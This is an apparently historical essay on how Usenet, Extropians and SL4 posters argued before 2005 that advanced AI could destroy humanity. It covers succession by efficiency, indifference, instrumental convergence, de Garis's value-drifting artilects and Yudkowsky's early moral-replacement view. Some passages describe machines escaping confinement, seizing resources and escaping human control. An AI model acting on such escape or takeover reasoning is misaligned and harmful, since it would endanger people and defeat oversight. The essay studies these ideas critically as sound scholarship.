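# Arguments for AI catastrophe on Usenet, the Extropians list and SL4 before 2005

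## The newsgroups, the mailing lists and what survives of them

In the 1990s and early 2000s, much of the debate about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would destroy humanity took place in online discussion groups. The main venues were Usenet, a distributed system of public newsgroups running since about 1980; the Extropians list, a mailing list of technological optimists started in 1991; and SL4, a smaller mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to discuss superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human. Programmers and students wrote many of the posts, and a few academics also took part. Some of these contributors later wrote the books and papers that brought the arguments into universities.

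An Extropians post of September 1996 describes an AI that destroys humanity as a side effect. This complicates a common account, in which early posters feared machines that would hate people or outwork them, and only later came to fear machines indifferent to them. Testing that account means reading dated posts, and how much they can prove depends on who could write in each venue and which posts survive.

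### The three venues

A Usenet newsgroup was a public notice board with no central owner. A user posted a message to a local server, usually at a university, a company or an internet provider. That server sent copies to neighbouring servers, which passed them on until servers around the world held the message. Each group had a subject, such as comp.ai.philosophy or sci.nanotech. Anyone with access to a server could read and, in most groups, post. In a few groups, including sci.nanotech, a moderator had to approve each message first. Usenet had no membership roll, so the number of people who read a given thread is unknown.

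A subscriber to a mailing list e-mailed a single address, and software forwarded the message to all the other subscribers. Whoever ran the software could set rules and expel people.

The Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation led by the philosopher Max More, ran the Extropians list. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) set out the outlook that the list's members shared to varying degrees. He called for "dynamic optimism", listed AI among the technologies that would transform lives for the better, and expected people to eventually merge with their machines. He also attacked environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions". A forecast of human extinction therefore went against the list's general optimism.

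Harvey Newstrom, a subscriber whom Yudkowsky (1999) quoted in *Re: Nextropians*, recalled that the Extropians list had at first admitted only paying members and barred them from copying posts to anyone else. By October 1996 newcomers joined by sending a request and received a welcome file, which the list's manager, David McFadzean (1996), posted publicly in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. The file describes subscribers interested in life extension, nanotechnology, AI and voluntary social institutions, many of them libertarians. It says the list is not "a forum for debating the basics", forbids fighting, and refers quarrels to a private legal code with a judge and an adjudicator for appeals. Still, on 5 February 2000 Julian Assange (2000), later the founder of WikiLeaks, asked whether there was a moderated or filtered version without the "area 51 debutantes".

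Yudkowsky had by then tried a more selective forum. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a list whose subscribers he would approve individually, and asked strangers to send him something like their intended first post or a reason he should want them. SL4 followed the next year. Its name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked ideas about future technology by how startling people find them. One early member, in *my recollection of how this all got started*, remembers SL4 as a split from Extropians for the most shocking ideas, above all human-level AI. SL4 had a moderator, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. According to SL4's website in 2004, the chat room was sometimes friendly to newcomers, unlike the mailing list.

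Issa Rice dates SL4's first e-mail to 6 February 2000 in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, citing the date index of the list's archive. An archived message of 2 April is consistent with that date, since in it Greg A (2000) quoted a post sent to the list on 12 March. SL4 was then hosted by OneList, a commercial service that appended credit-card advertisements to the messages. Greg A was replying to a thread about a *Washington Post* article, which reported a warning by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, that new technologies could bring about "something like extinction" within two generations.

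Extropians was many times busier than SL4, judging by the sequence numbers that archive software gave to messages. Yudkowsky's Extropians post of February 2002 is number 101383. If the count began with the public archive in July 1996, subscribers were writing about fifty messages a day. On SL4, *Paths to the Singularity*, from January 2002, is only number 2625, and Aleksei Riikonen's *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*, from February 2009, is number 19774. The SL4 figures are rough, since Greg A's message of April 2000 has a higher number than either, probably because someone added the earliest posts to the archive later.

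### The people

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988), in which robots succeed humans as their descendants. The Extropians welcome file recommended the book. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, popularised the term "Singularity". Robin Hanson did AI research at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist. In 1998 he edited *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and its list of 34 invitees included most of the people in these paragraphs.

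Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, published an article on electronic cash in a 1993 issue of *Extropy*, the Extropy Institute's magazine. The same issue carried an essay by Moravec. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, joined the Extropians list as a student in the mid-1990s and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Eugene Leitl was a prolific contributor who posted from a Munich university address, for example in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper* (Leitl, 2000). Yudkowsky, born in 1979, began posting as a teenager and co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Ben Goertzel, who was himself trying to build a general AI, both debated him on SL4.

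### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

Most of these people started from two ideas, even when they disputed the details. The older is the "intelligence explosion" of I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, the better machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

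Good had published a version of the idea in 1959. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a threat, quotes a passage from it. In the passage, Good names Utopia and the extermination of humanity as the possible outcomes and says the important thing is to give the machines the aim of serving people. The argument leaves the pace of improvement largely open. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the explosion would then be slow or fizzle out. Much of the later disagreement on the lists was about this point. Some posters expected a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability within days or weeks.

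Vinge first presented *Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March of that year. He adopted Good's idea of a runaway process and named four ways it might start: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might link themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of human affairs would stop working after it. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

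Vinge saw little prospect of stopping the development of superhuman machines. He argued that every advance in automation gives such an economic or military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also rejected a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler to confine such machines and examine their output safely. Vinge compared a confined fast machine to a person under house arrest whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and who would eventually find a way out. He expected strict built-in rules to make a machine less able than unrestricted rivals, so that competition among people would favour the dangerous models.

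He then named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result but barely explained why a superhuman machine would cause it, so the posters who predicted catastrophe had to supply the reason themselves. In one passage he even suggested that a creature built from nothing might turn out more benign than an enhanced human, because humans evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly.

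### Four arguments and a valley

Their reasons fall into a few types, which an example helps to distinguish. Suppose a powerful machine wants the land in a valley where several hundred people live.

The hostility argument is that machines would harm humans because they want to. In this version, the machine takes the valley because it resents the villagers or enjoys ruling them. It would drive them out even if the soil were worthless, but they would be safe if it bore them no ill will.

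The efficiency argument is that machines would displace humans because they use matter, energy or labour better. Here the machine gets more out of each field than the villagers can, and it can end up with the land without any malice. The argument has three forms. In the succession form, machines take over one job after another until the villagers have no part in running the valley. In the moral replacement form, the machine has the better claim to the land because a superior mind would put it to more valuable use. In the competition form, many machines copy themselves, and those that seize land leave more copies than those that hold back, so after enough generations nearly all the machines are the kind that seize land.

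The indifference argument is that an AI whose goals give humans no weight would destroy them as a side effect. For example, if such an AI needed a reservoir to cool its computers and an inhabited valley were the right shape, it would flood the valley with the villagers still in it. It would do this without any hostility toward them, and even if they farmed as well as any machine, because its goals give their survival no weight.

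Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued existence. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a way to something else. Yudkowsky called these "supergoals" and "subgoals" in his posts. A machine that wants to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to cure a disease would both want the valley, because both need room for computers. Convergence alone does not doom the villagers, since a machine that cared about them would want the land too but might build elsewhere. If machines are indifferent to the villagers, though, convergence widens the danger, because almost any goal would give a machine some reason to take the valley.

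The posters seldom used these labels. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, credit the term "instrumental convergence" to Bostrom, who built on Steve Omohundro's work on the "drives" of goal-seeking machines. Omohundro's work came after these posts. A post may make an argument without using its modern name, or come close to the argument but lack a premise, so the wording of each post matters.

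### The archives and their gaps

Usenet servers deleted old messages to save space, so a post survives only if somebody kept a copy. Deja News began a public archive in 1995. Google bought it in 2001 and added private collections that go back to 1981. Coverage of the early years is patchy, and authors could mark their posts to keep them out of the archive.

The Extropians record has a larger gap, because the list's public archive began only in July 1996. On 3 August 1996, in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, Max More (1996) told Leitl that no archive existed for the list's first five years and that a public one had started a couple of weeks earlier. McFadzean's welcome file of that October warned subscribers that their posts would appear in it. Muehlhauser wrote that discussions from before 1998 were private, by agreement among subscribers, and that publishing them would require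 everyone's permission, but public mirrors hold posts from 1996 and 1997. When the programmer Wei Dai pointed out the discrepancy under Muehlhauser's timeline, someone, evidently Muehlhauser himself, replied, "I probably got the year wrong."

We can mostly only guess what the missing five years contained, but *META: Ye Olde Liste, Subject Headers* (The Low Willow, 1996) gives some of the topics. Damien Sullivan, who signed himself The Low Willow, posted it that December after going through a megabyte of unread mail from about three years earlier. He reckoned that listing the topics would not really break the old closed-list policy. One was "Will Jupiter Brains consider us lunch?" A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. So someone on the list had asked around 1993 whether vast machine minds would consume humanity, but the public archive has neither the question nor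 the answers. Sullivan's mailbox also shows that private copies of some of the lost posts existed, but whether they still exist is unclear.

There is a second gap at the other end. The archive of the successor list, extropy-chat, begins about a year and a half after the old archive stops, according to a commenter on *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. SL4 was active in that period and fills part of the gap, though it had a narrower membership. E-mail and web addresses are also missing from some of the surviving copies. The host of the old archive blocked search engines, so until Wei Dai put up a mirror in 2012, few later writers could have come across the posts by chance.

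This may be one reason published histories pass over the lists. Burden and colleagues place the formation of online communities in the 2000s, and their account of the 1990s goes from Vinge to the futurist Ray Kurzweil without mentioning Extropians. A more recent reader of the archive, in *a double feature on the extropians*, was surprised by how much of the present debate about AI and extinction was already there in 1996. Muehlhauser's timeline is a good guide to what was in print before the lists, from Samuel Butler in 1863 onward, but it stops at 1993. His one paragraph on the lists credits them with many important new ideas but doesn't date any.

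Because the first five years are gone, the earliest surviving post that makes an argument shows only that the argument was circulating by that date, not that the post's author originated it. The idea may have come from a lost thread or a book. For example, Muehlhauser finds machines that seek self-preservation and resources in Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), published well before any of the lists existed.

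A selection of threads also can't show how common a view was. Of some 100,000 Extropians messages, later readers tend to quote the ones that look prescient. Many subscribers rarely posted, and Sullivan says he kept quiet for his first couple of years. The rules also skewed the record by discouraging debate about basics. When a premise went unchallenged, everyone may have agreed with it, or the doubters may have left.

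## Succession: machines that take over because they do everything better

In the succession argument, machines come to do every job better or more cheaply than people. Customers and investors give their money to whoever does the work best, so land, energy and materials pass to the machines or the firms that run them. This displaces people even though nobody wished them harm.

"Losing their place" can mean that people lose their jobs, lose political control, gradually change into something no longer human, or die. Showing that machines will take people's jobs does not show that people will die, and most of the argument's difficulties are in getting from the first claim to the second.

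The idea is much older than Usenet. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote in an 1863 letter that "We are ourselves creating our own successors" (quoted in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*). Good expected that people would no longer need to work, in a 1959 passage on the intelligence explosion reprinted in Muehlhauser's timeline. Moravec had developed the argument in the most detail by the early 1990s. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he observed that a growing share of essential human activity takes place outside human bodies and minds, and suggested that intelligent machines "may complete the trend".

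### Pigs in Cyberspace

The fullest version of this argument on Usenet is Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), a talk he wrote for a meeting of the American Library Association. Jason Asbahr posted it to alt.cyberpunk from a University of Houston address on 4 October 1992, and *Extropy* magazine printed it the following March. The surviving copy of the Usenet post has no replies.

Moravec expected robots to settle the rest of the solar system and then the galaxy, because human bodies are suited to little besides the Earth. The robots would at first compete by claiming empty territory. As that ran out, success would depend on getting more use from the matter and space they already held. The most valuable use would be computation, and eventually all matter in the inhabited universe would be calculating or storing something, forming what he called a cyberspace.

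People could live there by uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer (Moravec called it "downloading"). They would share the place with programs that had never been human, and all of them would have to sell discoveries, designs, art or services to buy the memory space and computing time they needed to live. Those that produce too little to cover their costs "eventually shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures". Moravec compared them to present-day corporations, which grow, split or fail according to how well they do in the market.

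Moravec's estimates of storage show why an uploaded human would do badly. He estimated that a human mind fits in less than 10^15 bits, but that it also needs a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, which might take a thousand times more, or 10^18 bits per person. An AI of equal intelligence needs neither. If everyone must pay for storage, the human would pay up to a thousand times more for the same amount of thinking. The human would also be slower, because software must first turn every transaction into something a person can recognise, such as a coin or a treasure chest. Moravec compared the human to someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

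Moravec expected a few humans to survive by selling human-flavoured art. The others would have a strong incentive to economise. They might drop the parts of the simulated body they never noticed, then replace some of their mental processes with better ones bought from the AIs, and continue until nothing human was left. People would therefore disappear through bankruptcy or a long series of sensible upgrades, even if they had no enemy. As a consolation, Moravec suggested that the superminds would occasionally remember human history in such detail that the people in it lived again, and he thought the present moment was "almost certainly" one of these memories.

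Moravec assumed without argument that the economy would be "something of a free market" in which everyone lives on current earnings. This leaves out inherited wealth, pensions, charity and law. The storage estimates are also rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them, since any lasting difference in running costs would have the same effect if nobody had another source of income.

### From less productive to eliminated

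By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at every task, because the better one still has limited time. This is economists' standard reply to the claim that a worker who is worse at everything must lose everything.

This reply holds in the following example, which uses invented numbers. In one day, a machine in the valley can write 100 engineering designs or clean 200 solar panels. A villager can write one design or clean 20 panels. Each design sells for $10. Using the machine to clean panels for a day means losing $1,000 worth of designs, so each clean panel costs the machine's owner $5. Although the machine cleans ten times as fast as the villager, the owner would do better to pay him $2 a panel, saving $3 on each. The villager would then earn $40 a day instead of the $10 he could make from designing.

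The villager has his job cleaning panels because machines are scarce. A day of the machine's time is worth $1,000 only while there are too few machines to write all the designs that customers will buy at that price. If anyone could get another machine for $100 a day, including construction, power and repairs, it could clean 200 panels a day at 50 cents each. Nobody would then pay the villager more than 50 cents a panel, so he would earn at most $10 a day for cleaning 20.

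Whether he can live on $10 a day depends on what living costs. Suppose he needs an acre to grow his food, the acre rents for $2 a day, and his other needs come to $5. He has $3 left over. But a computing firm could cover the same acre in solar panels and processors and earn $50 a day from it, after all costs except rent. The firm can easily outbid him, and could have done so even when he earned $40. His work is still worth $10 a day to somebody, and every trade he makes still benefits both sides, but he starves because he can no longer afford the land that grew his food. Comparative advantage implies that a person can find work at some wage, but it doesn't guarantee that the wage will be enough to live on.

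Michael Wiik added the cost of damage to the calculation in a September 1996 Extropians post. He suggested that humans might not be useful enough for an AI to keep around if they were going to damage its equipment at random, and compared them to an obnoxious houseguest who has to shape up or leave. In the valley, employing a villager who does $10 worth of cleaning and breaks a $15 panel every day loses $5 a day, even if the villager works for free.

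The example so far assumes that the villager rents his acre. If he owns it, nobody can outbid him for it, and he can turn down the $50 and keep feeding himself. If he owns two acres, he can farm one and rent out the other, and the machines will have made him richer than his neighbours ever were. To conclude that people will die, the succession argument therefore needs the further premise that most people own nothing except their labour, or that they will not be able to keep what they own.

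Moravec himself later described the rise in the price of land and materials in his book *Robot*. Joy (2000) reprinted the passage in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*. Moravec expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He also thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output and using the money to support people.

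### Retirement on Earth

Moravec had already worked out such a plan in his essay *The Age of Robots* (1993), which predicted four generations of general-purpose robot, from machines with the brainpower of a reptile in 2000–2010 to machines that reason like humans in 2030–2040. The robots would take over so much work that the average working day would have to fall to almost nothing for everyone to keep a job.

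The first difficulty he saw was that money would stop circulating. If robots ran the farms and factories, people could not all live by amusing one another, because a service economy depends on farm and factory workers spending their wages on services, and robots would not do that. Money would pile up in the automated industries, and in the "ridiculous extreme" robots would fill warehouses with goods that no one could pay for.

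Moravec thought ownership could support people after machines replaced them at work. An employer can replace a worker with something more efficient, but under existing law an owner remains an owner until he sells. Moravec mentioned a proposal by James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec himself preferred to tax robot companies, pay the money out through social security, and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". He called this the long, comfortable retirement of the original human race. He thought people would adapt well, since hunter-gatherers had a good deal of leisure, and would form tribes of common interest like those on Usenet, which he estimated had about ten million subscribers.

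This answers the ownership question as long as people can enforce their claims, and Moravec specified how they would. Robots would have no vote. Designers would make them enjoy their work, so keeping them in bondage would take no force. Each robot company would have laws built into its motives, including a duty to suppress companies that broke the rules, and antitrust provisions would split up any that grew too large. Anyone who wanted to become a robot would have to give up legal standing as a human, accept a severance payment and leave the planet.

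Some of the plan's weak points appear in the essay itself. Companies would move away from tribes that taxed too heavily, which limits what voters can demand. Companies competing for customers would also build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Moravec treated this as marketing, but the arrangement depends on human votes, and he gave no reason why a company able to steer its customers could not also steer voters on its tax rate.

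Moravec expected control to fail first in space. Companies' research divisions would move there to escape taxes and run large experiments, and some would outlive their parent companies. Far from human voters, they would redesign themselves, and their built-in laws would gradually stop mattering. In an interview that Charles Platt published in *Wired* in 1995, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec called them "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In Platt's account, they return to trouble Earth's pampered retirees and convert all the local materials into machines.

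*The Age of Robots* describes a frontier where neighbours eat whoever falls behind and reorganise the victim's matter, energy and useful thoughts for their own purposes. Moravec thought this might be the routine fate of humans who stayed too long on Earth, though a few might escape into deep space, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds.

By this point Moravec was describing a failure of legal protection rather than a market. A retired human whom a stronger neighbour takes apart for materials has not simply lost customers, as a bankrupt firm has. Moravec used efficiency to explain why the machines would have the power to do this, and competition among them to explain why they would use it. His first step, that machines will do the work better, explains only why humans would retire on pensions, not why machines would kill them.

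### What the sci.nanotech threads contain

Two threads in the moderated newsgroup sci.nanotech contain less of the succession argument than their titles suggest. Most of the posts are about nanotechnology, the proposed technique of building things atom by atom with tiny machines, some of which could copy themselves.

Ian (1992), posting from the biochemistry department at Bristol, started the first thread, *Evolution and nanotech*, on 21 August. He imagined a tank of nanomachines that make telephones and replace themselves as they wear out. A cosmic ray damages one machine's program, so it stops making telephones and only copies itself. Its copies soon fill the tank. Ian asked how designers could prevent this in machines released into a patient or the environment. The moderator, J. Storrs Hall (JoSH), replied that engineers knew enough to build both machines that evolve and machines that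 don't, and that building machines that evolve would be antisocial. Ten days later Thomas McKendree suggested safeguards, such as disabling the copying function before production starts.

Ian's tank is a small-scale example of succession, except that the machines displace other machines, the ones that make telephones. Sushil Louis, a computer scientist at Indiana University, moved the discussion to AI on 15 September. He found an AI on the internet "much more scary" than runaway nanomachines. He argued that the AI would certainly evolve because copying is easy there, and that within days, months or perhaps years it might know more than the whole human race. "How can you stop replication?" he asked. In the same post he quoted Nick Szabo's prediction that someone would design evolving machines on purpose, "just for a neat hack". Louis did not say what would happen to people, or why knowing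 more would lead the AI to take anything from them.

The second thread, "Surviving", dates from January 1993. Ian and Malcolm McMahon, who posted from the University of Warwick, discussed how to keep home nanotechnology out of the hands of murderers. McMahon listed five things that scared him, and Ian quoted the list in full in his reply of 22 January. The first three were a programmable disease, a machine that sorts uranium atoms for a bomb, and a software bug in medical nanomachines. The fourth was the mess people would make of the transition from a society built on paid work, and the fifth was how little thought AI researchers seemed to give to motivation.

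The fourth and fifth items on that list are the two halves of the succession argument, but nobody in the exchange connected them. Ian answered the fourth with "Transition to what?" and wrote that the fifth "went straight over my head". Clarke (1993), in *The Industirial Egg or Why Nano?*, thought the employment problem had already arrived and asked what laid-off IBM workers were going to do.

McMahon explained the fifth fear on 25 January. He wrote that genes and culture program human beings for their own purposes, and that AI researchers had neglected the question of where a machine's motives would come from. They seemed to assume that it would copy human motives, in which case "we'd be in big trouble". McMahon was worried that a machine might be too much like a person, which has nothing to do with efficiency. Vinge similarly suggested that year that an enhanced human could be more dangerous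 than a creature built from scratch. McMahon's next post, two days later, returned to the design of replicators.

In March 1997 Chris Phoenix argued in the group that new forms of life and thought would one day be to humans what adults are to two-year-olds. Robert Eachus replied that the new life forms were possible, "and they are us". If he was right, people would become the new life forms rather than lose their place to them. Leitl forwarded the reply to the Extropians list.

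By early 1993, readers of sci.nanotech were worrying about mass unemployment, machines that evolve beyond human control, and what an AI would want, but in these threads they treated the three as separate problems. The argument that connects the first two reached Usenet from outside, through Moravec's talk.

### De Garis and the artilect

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who later ran a "brain builder" group in Kyoto, published two papers on the subject before Moravec's talk. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), published in the magazine of the main American AI society, he predicted that the politics of the next century would center on which species was to be dominant, and called for a world conference. He set out the reasoning in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in May 1989 and published in a philosophy journal. There he used "artilect", short for artificial intellect,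 to mean a machine far more intelligent than any human.

Moravec's machines displace people by working better, but De Garis was more concerned with how machines' attitudes might change. An artilect would improve itself by trying random changes to its own structure and keeping those that worked. It would need a standard to judge whether a change worked, but it would have none when it altered the structures at the top of its design, because nothing above them could judge them. De Garis thought it might then have to fall back on survival, the standard biology uses. Humans, being less intelligent, could not foresee the results. The artilect's "moral circuits" might change until it no longer felt any sympathy for people. If materials then ran short, it might decide to reduce the load on the planet by removing the "hungriest" of the inferior species. De Garis pointed out that people kill mosquitoes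 and cattle without qualms.

In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) wrote that artilects might find humanity "so inferior and such a pest" that they should exterminate it. Later readers associate him with machines that see humans as pests, but the word "pest" does not occur in his 1990 paper. He did warn there that a machine might "turn against humanity", but in the one case he worked through, the machine has merely stopped caring and wants the materials. That is closer to the indifference argument than to hatred, and he wrote it seven years before the Extropians post of September 1996. His work does not fit well with the common account that fear of hostile machines came first and fear of indifferent ones much later.

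De Garis reached his conclusion partly by definition. He accepted that engineers would build intelligent machines that obeyed completely, but he excluded them because they "are not artilects according to my conception of the word". His remaining claim, that a machine free to rewrite its own values might come to value anything, is hard to dispute, but it doesn't explain why anyone would build such a machine when an obedient one was available. Hall's reply to Ian, that engineers can choose to build machines that don't evolve, applies here too. De Garis argued that people would build artilects anyway, because military powers would refuse to stop in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots", and because some people would want artilects for their own sake.

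He called those people Cosmists, because they would see building artilects as the next phase of evolution and expect the new minds to leave for the stars. Their opponents, whom he called Terras and later Terrans, would want humans to stay dominant on Earth. He foresaw a war between the two groups, and by 2001 he was predicting billions of deaths. In that forecast, humans kill one another over whether to build artilects, before any exist.

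Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* on the Extropians list, summarised a *Wired* interview with de Garis and compared his forecast with Moravec's. In both futures the advanced machines go into space and humans keep the Earth. Moravec thought this would bring a period of stability, while de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists and try to destroy them. Finney noted that de Garis was still working on a brain of a million neurons and had "a ways to go before his machines take over".

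### Those who welcomed it and those who feared it

People who expected the same outcome could still disagree about whether it was bad. Paul Fernhout spent nine months as a visitor at Moravec's laboratory in 1986. His essay *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, written around 1992, describes a researcher there telling him that intelligent spacefaring robots would make humans obsolete in about fifty years. Fernhout was frightened because the man thought this was a good thing, was working as hard as he could to bring it about, and was skilled enough to have some chance of succeeding.

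Moravec welcomed the succession too. In *The Age of Robots* he left readers to choose whether humanity would have "produced a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. He saw the machines as humanity's descendants, so he did not consider it a catastrophe if they outlived us. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took a similar view. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he expected people to improve their brains in stages and eventually "entirely replace" them using nanotechnology.

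Others were appalled. The programme of the 1991 Ars Electronica festival described Moravec's forecast as a "horror scenario" of a society that would work very nicely without humans. According to *Moravec's Mind Age*, a review forwarded to the Extropians list in April 1997, Moravec reported that a few critics had called *Mind Children* "horrific" and "immoral". The reviewer found this curious because the ideas did not seem strange to anyone brought up on science fiction.

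De Garis wrote in 2001 that he was both a Cosmist and a Terran. He wrote that never building an artilect would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species, because he considered an artilect worth far more. He also wrote that the long term kept him awake at night.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the successors count as "us". If a person who replaces her neurons one at a time is still herself at the end, then Moravec's series of upgrades has no victims. He thought the process would preserve her personality, but he also wrote that the final mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Gradual replacement also doesn't help people who decline it, because his own forecast has them staying on Earth and being eaten by stronger neighbours.

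### Kling's objection

Rob Kling, who studied the social effects of computing at Indiana University, questioned whether anyone would build such machines. He organised a symposium there on 6 March 1999 called "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", prompted by new books from Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld. More than 300 people came. Gary Chapman reported on it in his *Los Angeles Times* column, *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999). Kling told Chapman that the authors were "extremely good at circumventing the industrial and economic ramifications of their predictions". He asked whether superintelligent machines grow, spring up or are "built by companies".

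Chapman argued that companies build the machines customers want, and manufacturers want robot arms that do one thing well. Almost no customers, he said, were asking for general superintelligence. Kling added that the real trouble came from dependence on "dumb" systems, such as the old software that people expected to fail at the start of 2000.

The charge is not quite fair to Moravec, who had written at length about companies. He expected general-purpose robots to succeed as personal computers had, because a machine with many uses sells in large numbers and so becomes cheaper to make. He has been right about demand. The leading AI companies now sell general-purpose models, and the same model may write software for one customer and answer legal questions for another.

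Specialised machines would not have kept people in work either. A thousand machines that each do one job could put as many people out of work as one machine that does all thousand jobs. Companies do pay for machines that serve a particular purpose, and replacing an expensive worker is such a purpose.

Kling's question is more damaging to the claim that resources pass to the machines. A company that builds a machine owns it, and the machine's earnings belong to the shareholders. In the valley, the $50 an acre goes to whoever owns the computing firm. The villagers may still lose their land, but to other people, and courts and voters have ways of dealing with that. For machines to succeed humanity as a whole, they must at some point stop being property. Moravec described how this could happen with research divisions that outlive their parent companies, and de Garis with an artilect that rewrites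 its own values. Both accounts depend on humans losing control, which machines don't cause just by doing better work.

On 22 March, Max More forwarded a syndicated version of the column to the Extropians list. This version, *When humans are obsolete* (1999), carries the name of a different journalist, Greg Miller. The column also mentions the philosopher John Searle's argument that computers manipulate symbols without grasping their meaning. On 24 March, Lee Daniel Crocker and Yudkowsky were debating whether a machine could be conscious, which has no bearing on who would own it.

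## Moral replacement: the claim that a better mind would be right to replace us

Under the moral replacement argument, a villager's ownership of his acre doesn't protect him from a mind that would use it better, and people who could stop that mind ought not to. This differs from the succession argument, under which he can refuse to let the computing firm have the land.

Yudkowsky defended this position on the Extropians list in 1998 and 1999, when he was about nineteen. He argued over many posts that there may be an objective morality, meaning facts about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. A superintelligence, he reasoned, would discover those facts and act on them, and they might require it to use the matter in human bodies for something better. In his view, people should not resist in that case, and they should not build the machine in a way that rules out this outcome.

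### Goals that can be true or false

Yudkowsky (1997), in *Ethics and Morality*, compared ethics to physics. The laws of physics depend on complex numbers, which nobody can picture, and humans had no say in them. He thought right and wrong were facts of the same kind, and that nobody, including him, knew what they were. For all anyone knew, he wrote, the Holocaust was wonderful and liberty was the greatest evil. He compared people who protected their own goals to someone trying to protect a belief that the Earth is flat.

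By January 1999 Yudkowsky was calling this outlook Externalism, and he gave it three rules. The first was that morality is a reality outside ourselves, so questions of right and wrong are questions of true and false. The second was that nobody knows what morality is, so anything people say about it is a guess. The third was that human instincts have no influence on it, so it is probably as strange as quantum physics.

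Yudkowsky was not sure that any such morality existed. In December, Finney had asked him how anyone could single out the true moral system, given that every program that ranks actions counts as a moral system and there are infinitely many programs. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know and could only hope there was an explanation.

Yudkowsky acted on the hope that something has objective value because he thought the possibility of life being meaningless "cancels out" when one is deciding how to spend one's efforts (*Singularity Analysis*, 1998). Let p be the probability that something has objective value, and let V be the value of an action if so. If nothing has value, every action is worth zero, so the action's expected value is p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V. A smaller p reduces the value of all actions in proportion and leaves their order unchanged, so unless p is zero, one can choose as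 if it were 1.

The calculation leaves out a third case, in which things matter, but only to beings who care about them. The villager's survival is then worth a great deal to the villager and does not cancel out. Yudkowsky knew of this case but dismissed it, writing that to call a value subjective means that "evolution is pulling my strings". Yudkowsky (1998) told another subscriber, Paul Hughes, that anyone who put survival first was embracing "genetic puppet strings". But a desire can have evolved and still be worth satisfying. He wrote in *Singularity Analysis* that evolution also produced the human capacity for seeking truth, and he did not reject that capacity for having evolved.

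### Why a superintelligence would follow it

*Singularity Analysis* also gives Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that a superintelligence would act on moral facts. His argument concerns a seed AI, a program designed to improve its own code until it becomes superintelligent. Its programmers might give it some goals that have a rational justification and others that are arbitrary. If an arbitrary goal fades out during any redesign, it never comes back, because nothing supported it except that it was already there. The AI can work out a justified goal again from the reasons for it, so after enough redesigns only the justified goals are left. Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that beyond some point this result becomes certain, at least for any seed AI that humans could design. He thought it was wishful thinking to expect to go on enjoying chocolate after the Singularity.

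The reasoning assumes that the AI already prefers justified goals to unjustified ones. That preference is itself a goal, which somebody would have to build into the AI.

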